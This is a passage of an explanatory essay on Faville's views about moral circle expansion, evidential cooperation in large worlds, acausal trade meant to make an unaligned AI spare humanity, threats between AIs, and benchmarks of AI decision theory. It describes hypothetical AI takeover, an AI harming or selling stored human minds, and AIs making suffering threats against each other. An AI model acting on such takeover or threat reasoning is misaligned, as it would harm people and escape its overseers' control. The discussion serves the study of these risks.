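An average can hide this danger. Faville suggests scoring attitudes from −3 to 3 and multiplying the negative scores before averaging. Without a multiplier, two hypothetical societies of five people with scores of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 3, −2, −2) both average 1. If hatred does three times as much harm as the same amount of concern does good, the multiplier is 3, and the first society still scores 1 but the second scores (9 − 12)/5 = −0.6. A campaign that turned the first society into the second would have produced three devoted supporters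 but done more harm than good. With a multiplier below 2.25, however, the second society's score would be positive.

Faville is very confident that advocates should pay some attention to hatred, and finds it somewhat plausible that they should focus on it almost exclusively. In practice, they might avoid controversial tactics and campaign for institutional reforms instead of asking people to change their diets. He would like animal advocates to welcome people who disagree with them on other political issues, and to do more non-aggressive outreach to conservatives, poorer communities and the global South.

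Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a counterargument in 2013. People who try to influence the far future will be disproportionately altruistic, so few of the agents who succeed should want to harm others. This is a good reason to expect hatred to be rare among them. The argument is less reassuring if one person or a small group ends up with power, since they may have sought it for other reasons. A single sadist could then cause suffering on a huge scale.

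### Fish, dogs and other priorities

One reader of the essay had noticed that people assume fish welfare campaigns expand the moral circle and dog welfare campaigns don't. The reader thought advocates should test such claims before building strategies on them, for example by checking whether a fish campaign changes how people treat shrimp. Faville explained the assumption by imagining that people keep their present values but become much better at acting on them. Many people already accept that dogs' interests matter, so dogs would probably do well, and fish would not. If lock-in fixes which species count, adding as many as possible is therefore urgent.

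But if lock-in fixes a more general principle, such as caring about all sentient life, it may matter less which species a campaign focuses on. Fish campaigns would then be useful mainly because they reinforced the principle, and dog campaigns might do the same. Faville thinks it is debatable how far concern for one species spreads to others. He gives pets a higher priority than most effective altruists do, partly because he is more certain that they are sentient and thinks advocacy for them is less likely to backfire. He would still usually give extra resources to farmed or wild animals.

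His earlier summary of two unpublished draft reports is more ambitious than the essay. In it, Faville writes that astronomical numbers of animals could suffer on farms, in the wild and in simulations, and that protecting them seems to require moral concern that is nearly universal and hard to reverse. Even a small group that refused to care about animals could cause astronomical suffering if it lasted long enough. He therefore suggests that advocates preserve their ability to reach every part of humanity, which he expects to get harder, mainly because of lock-in. He adds that advocacy for digital minds carries somewhat more risk of harm than advocacy for animals.

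Faville also thinks that most effective animal charities help in the long term even if they focus on the present, especially when they promote alternative foods or reach neglected groups without provoking a backlash. Ending factory farming would also reduce the risks of pandemics, climate change and food shortages, which could contribute to a permanent collapse of civilisation.

### A stronger case and its critics

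In *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion over reducing extinction risk through artificial intelligence alignment* (2018), Jacy Reese Anthis makes the bolder claim that improving the future could do more good than ensuring humanity's survival. Anthis argues that the far future may not be good on balance and could be very bad, and that few people are working to widen moral concern. Faville doesn't try to settle which would do more good. He says that if preventing extinction turned out to be extremely good for animals, it should take priority over advocacy for them. Even then, extending concern to future generations could be very important, because it might lead present decision-makers to take fewer risks with humanity's survival.

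The two also have similar doubts about targeting AI developers. Anthis wrote in reply to a critic that it would be difficult to move a small group like AI researchers far from the views of the people around them. He was also unsure that advocates for digital minds would make much progress, and thought animal advocates should usually concentrate on farmed animals for now.

Others question whether moral circle expansion should be a priority. A commenter on the 2022 forum post *Why I'm skeptical of moral circle expansion as a cause area* observed that it matters whether moral progress is inevitable and whether it lasts, but that the answers can count both for and against prioritizing the work. If concern for animals would spread anyway, advocates can expect to succeed, but their work makes little difference. If it spreads only with constant effort, their work is more important but also more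 likely to fail. Faville's belief in lock-in gives him a partial answer, because advocates would have to keep up the effort only until values became fixed. After that, however, they would have little chance to correct their mistakes.

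## Cooperation, trade and threats between agents that never meet

An AI with the wrong values might still spare humanity if agents elsewhere in the universe gave it a reason to. Threats between it and other agents might also lead it to cause more suffering than its values alone would. Faville discusses both possibilities in LessWrong comments responding to other people's proposals, where he also touches on the idea of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

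### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Caspar Oesterheld introduced evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) in 2017 under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality", according to the EA Forum's topic page on ECL. The proposal is to act partly for the values of distant agents who reason as you do, because if you do this, that is evidence that they do the same for your values.

The argument starts with the size of the universe. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* explains that the whole universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe, and may be infinite. Most of it is so far away that nothing we sent could ever reach it. A universe that large probably contains many agents who make decisions much as you do, although some want different things.

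The next premise comes from evidential decision theory. If your cooperating is evidence that a distant agent who reasons like you also cooperates, that is a reason to cooperate. A FAQ, also titled *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, notes that other theories may lead to similar conclusions, such as functional decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that similar agents also run.

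Cooperation also requires that you care about what happens in places you will never reach, and that both sides can gain from a compromise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you and a distant agent can each either produce 10 units of what you value yourselves, or compromise by producing 7 units of that and 7 units of what the other values. If you both compromise, you each end up with 14 units instead of 10.

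Let c be the amount by which your decision to compromise raises the probability that the other agent does the same. If you compromise, you lose 3 units locally and can expect 7c more units elsewhere, so evidential decision theory recommends compromising if c is above 3/7, or about 43%. Causal decision theory counts only the loss of 3 units, because your choice has no effect on the other agent.

In most proposals for acausal trade, each party wants to verify that the other is cooperating. According to the FAQ, ECL doesn't require this. It does require some idea of what the other agents value and can do. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats ECL as a bargaining problem in which the parties have incomplete information and must settle on one of many compromises.

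DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, challenges the premise about similar reasoning. He doubts that ECL can guide humans and early AIs, and probably advanced superintelligences as well. In his model of decision-making, an agent's choices plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share its values than with those of agents who don't. If c were only 10% for agents with different values, you would give up 3 units for an expected 0.7. Your choice would still be good evidence about agents who share your values, but they don't need a compromise with you.

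Some s-risk researchers have argued that ECL should change which causes people prioritize. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* disputes this. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on ECL from 2017 to 2025, including some of the center's own, but says ECL is not currently one of the center's research priorities.

Faville has written publicly about ECL only in a few lines of one comment. He says he is "pretty uncertain" about how it works out, and gives a 15% chance that humanity survives misaligned AI through something like it. He doesn't explain the figure. Most of the comment is about a different kind of deal, in which civilisations insure one another against AI takeover.

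### Paying an AI to spare humanity

The comment is in a long discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a 2024 LessWrong post by David Matolcsi. He proposes that if humanity succeeds in aligning AI and spreads through the universe, it should run many convincing simulations of civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. An AI that takes over in one of these simulations would get 10 planets in the real universe if it leaves the people unharmed, and at most a server to run on if it harms them.

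An unaligned AI that took over the real Earth would have trouble telling whether it was in such a simulation. By sparing humanity, it would lose one planet if it was in the real world and gain 10 if it was in a simulation. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare humanity if it puts the chance of being in a simulation above 1/11, or about 9%.

Matolcsi sees this as a form of acausal trade, in which people in worlds where alignment succeeds give something up in exchange for the survival of people in worlds where it fails. One commenter objected that nobody today can bind their future self to keep the bargain. Matolcsi then settled for promising to support the scheme if he is still alive and no serious new objection has come up.

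He also lists ways the plan could fail. The AI might not take simulations seriously, or might kill a great many people while seizing power. Sparing Earth could also slow its expansion into space. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would reduce the resources the AI could reach by at most one part in a hundred million, a loss he thinks humanity could repay.

Nate Soares replied that the simulations themselves make no difference. An AI that cares about the whole universe will decide based on how much the surviving civilisations can offer it, not how many copies of it they run. Soares doubted that they could offer enough. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world constantly splits into branches. If humanity is on course to fail, the branches in which the same people survive may make up an extremely small share of the total.

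If survival depended on 75 quantum coin flips all landing the right way, the surviving branches would make up 2^−75 of the total, or about 2.6 × 10^−23. Soares reckons the survivors would struggle to buy a single star for the people in the other branches, even if they gave up everything. He meant 75 flips as a threshold, not an estimate of humanity's chances, but he guessed that if people die, the branches in which versions of those same people survive make up an even smaller share. Branches that split off decades earlier could do better, because different people would have been born, but their inhabitants would have many more lost civilisations to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

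Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggested that civilisations could insure one another before they know how they will fare. In his example, three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. If AIs take over other planets, each planet is willing to spend up to a thousandth of its future resources paying them to spare the inhabitants. With this insurance, everyone survives unless all three planets lose control, so each planet's chance of survival rises from 50% to 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

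Soares compared this to asking people to share an insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. A competent civilisation could think a little longer, realise that it was in little danger, and refuse to join. He also expected failures to be correlated. If alignment were too hard for one planet in the example, it might be too hard for all three, and the chance of survival could fall back to 50%.

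Greenblatt answered that the situation resembles counterfactual mugging, in which an updateless agent pays even though it knows it has lost the coin toss. All the civilisations would have wanted the deal before they found out how competent they were. He also thought it very unlikely that AI would take over more than 99.9% of the civilisations that look about as competent as ours, and the remaining 0.1% would easily have enough resources to rescue the rest.

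### Trading with an agent that may never exist

Faville first replied that present-day humans can't make the trade, because they have no way to rescue aliens or to make their decisions depend on what aliens decide. The trader would be a future aligned AI acting on humanity's behalf. If humanity fails at alignment, that AI will never exist, so anyone who agrees to the deal will have helped humanity and received nothing.

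An updateless agent might accept anyway, because it judges the deal ex ante, before it learns how things turned out. Greenblatt had understood Soares to put the probability of an AI takeover at about 85%, which leaves 15% for an aligned AI. To a partner that uses the 15% figure, an offer of 100 planets is worth 15 planets in expectation (0.15 × 100), so it should accept if sparing or rescuing humanity takes less than 15 planets' worth of resources. If it used a probability of 2^−75 instead, even an offer of 10^22 stars would be worth only about a quarter of a star.

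The 15% expresses uncertainty about whether humanity is on course to succeed, while the 2^−75 is the share of branches that survive if humanity is on course to fail. Soares also makes this distinction. Someone can be unsure whether humanity will survive and still believe that nearly all branches will go the same way. Faville claims that the relevant figure for plausible trading partners is close to the 15%.

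Faville sees two advantages in trading with agents that may not exist. Those that are desperate to avoid disaster, as many humans are, may offer very good terms, and a larger pool of partners lets a trader be more selective. But the trader will often get nothing back, so its partner must offer enough to make up for this, as the predictor in counterfactual mugging does. Faville expects that partners will very often do so. He concedes that agents who want insurance may prefer partners that do exist, because they care more about avoiding a bad outcome than about doing well on average.

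To trade in this way, an agent has to ignore some of what it knows. Faville separates physical facts about a civilisation's history from logical facts about what kind of AI such a civilisation would build. Both kinds are needed to tell whether humanity succeeds. He imagines the partner taking account of the physical facts up to some point in time, plausibly late enough to include people alive today, but ignoring some of the logical ones. He compares this to ignoring a digit of pi. Two agents can bet on the digit, even though it is already fixed, as long as neither looks it up.

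Soares had argued that a civilisation can't easily ignore its own competence, which is closely tied to how it reasons. It seemed to him that the deal would no longer hold once a party examined its terms. Faville agreed that humans and aliens probably can't easily ignore their own competence, but saw no reason why the same should apply to the AIs that would trade for them. An aligned AI could reason well even if its makers had nearly failed to build it.

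That is a good answer to the objection about competence, but it doesn't settle how much the partner should ignore. Humanity's offer could lose almost all its value if the partner took account of a few more logical facts, but a partner that ignored many more would have to consider offers from agents that never had a realistic chance of existing.

Faville names several other obstacles. The partner might have a better deal that it must start at once or that takes all its resources. Searching for humanity's AI might use more resources than the trade is worth, which he finds plausible for some aliens but not for an unaligned AI from Earth. Each trade might increase the resources needed for later ones. The partner might strongly dislike what humanity's AI asks of it, or that AI might restrict how the partner could use what it receives in return. Faville is also unsure how many AIs from Earth would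 be updateless.

Soares thought it more likely that an unaligned AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens in its own part of the universe, who might have strange plans for them. After a private discussion with Matolcsi, he conceded that one of his technical arguments was wrong and that the share of aliens who would help out of contractual obligation, rather than on a whim, is larger than he had implied. But he still expected the result to be weird rather than nice.

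### The survival estimates

Faville's rough guess is a 30% chance that humanity survives misaligned AI to a substantial extent through some kind of insurance trade, if it doesn't survive in a way that takes fewer resources. He also roughly guesses 15% for survival through something like ECL and 10% for schemes that look similar but differ more substantially. He states no condition for the last two figures and doesn't say whether the outcomes overlap, so adding the three together would not give an overall chance of survival. The 15% for ECL is separate from the 15% chance of an aligned AI.

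Faville doesn't think working out insurance schemes is important or urgent, though he thinks understanding when acausal deals work in general could be both. If humanity has any bargaining power, he would rather use it to keep people out of terrible situations than to increase the proportion who end up in very good ones. He gives even higher priority to less parochial goals.

The discussion also covered whether we are in a simulation ourselves. Matolcsi would prefer to fill his simulations with beings that act like people but feel nothing, so he took his own consciousness as some evidence that he isn't in one. Faville sided with a commenter who disagreed. He argued that a mind's reasoning has no direct access to whether the mind is conscious, so its answer can't depend on that. In his view, people are free to identify only with their conscious selves, but from an impartial point of view what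 matters is how their reasoning influences the world.

Another commenter replied that a being without experiences has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, so people who believe they are conscious can know that they are. Even if that is right, an unconscious copy would still say and do the same things, which is enough for Faville's point about decisions.

### Threats

Agents that can trade without meeting may also be able to threaten each other. An AI might threaten to create suffering that another AI wants to prevent and carry out the threat if the other refuses its demands, which could be an agential s-risk.

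Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* explains a policy from Eliezer Yudkowsky that is meant to remove the incentive to make threats. Suppose one player proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Under this policy, the other player accepts an offer of $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so the unfair offer earns less than an even split. The target of a threat can likewise give in just rarely enough that the threatener expects to lose by making it. If the threatener would gain 9 units when the target gives in and lose 1 unit by carrying out the threat when the target refuses, the target should give in less than 10% of the time.

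Faville doubted that this policy would prevent threats, even among updateless agents. It works if the threatener responds to the target's policy by leaving the target alone. But the threatener can instead commit to making threats regardless of the target's policy. A target that adapts to that commitment will give in. Each side therefore wants to hold firm while the other adapts. If both hold firm, the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, which can be the worst outcome for both.

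Being updateless doesn't determine which side adapts to the other, because they may start from different beliefs. A target that expects most threateners to adapt will refuse every threat, while a threatener that expects most targets to adapt will keep making threats.

Faville suggests that different targets could cooperate, which might break this symmetry in their favour. He thinks threateners may have advantages too, but doesn't name any. A target could also make its response depend on the threatener. For example, he describes a target that refuses more often if the threatener accurately predicted its response before deciding whether to threaten it, and less often otherwise. This might avoid some disasters, but it would also reward threateners for not making predictions.

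Samin thinks the target should ignore how the threatener makes decisions. It should respond to a stone with "Threat" written on it as it would to a thinking opponent, because targets that treat stones differently will have more stones thrown at them. One commenter objected that a driver will swerve to avoid a boulder, which gives other agents a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin answered that a sensible agent swerves for natural boulders, but not for one that someone put there to make it swerve. He therefore expects smart agents not to threaten each other. His answer gives targets a reason to want a reputation for refusing, but threateners have a similar reason to want a reputation for never backing down.

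Faville also mentions an argument that agents who can see each other's reasoning should be able to avoid most of the harm from carrying out threats, even if they can't prevent threats altogether. CLR studies renegotiation clauses, which have a similar aim. None of this persuaded him that it is unimportant to prevent harmful threats by or against the AIs humanity deploys.

Refusing threats can be the best policy overall and still lead to harm when someone carries one out. Faville posted a question on LessWrong titled *How should I talk about optimal but not subgame-optimal play?* In game theory, a strategy is subgame-optimal if it remains the best choice at every point the game could reach. Paying in counterfactual mugging is not subgame-optimal.

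### Decision theory in current AI models

How far these arguments apply to real AI systems depends partly on which decision theory the systems follow. A team at Redwood Research has begun to measure this with DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's. Oesterheld, who introduced ECL, wrote most of the questions.

According to Epoch AI, which publishes results from the benchmark, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers and test how well a model reasons. Random guessing scores 40% on these, and the benchmark's makers believe a score close to 100% is achievable because a second expert checked every answer. The other 130 questions test attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box. Anthropic describes the 407 reasoning questions as part of a wider index of conceptual reasoning, which covers questions, such as those about acausal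 trade, that people can't practically verify and must settle mainly by argument.

Training can change a model's attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin* describes an experiment in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, in settings resembling the twin prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but under causal decision theory each should defect. After the training, 24 of the model's answers to the attitude questions had moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, while only 2 had moved the other way.

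If other models changed in the same way, they would be less likely to cooperate with their own copies or with distant agents. But this was one model, and its answers to a questionnaire may not predict what it would do when something was at stake. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 trials. Faville suggests that research on decision theory could make even a misaligned AI less harmful, but this would require developers to be able to influence how such systems decide. The Kimi experiment is some evidence that they can, and that they might do so by accident.
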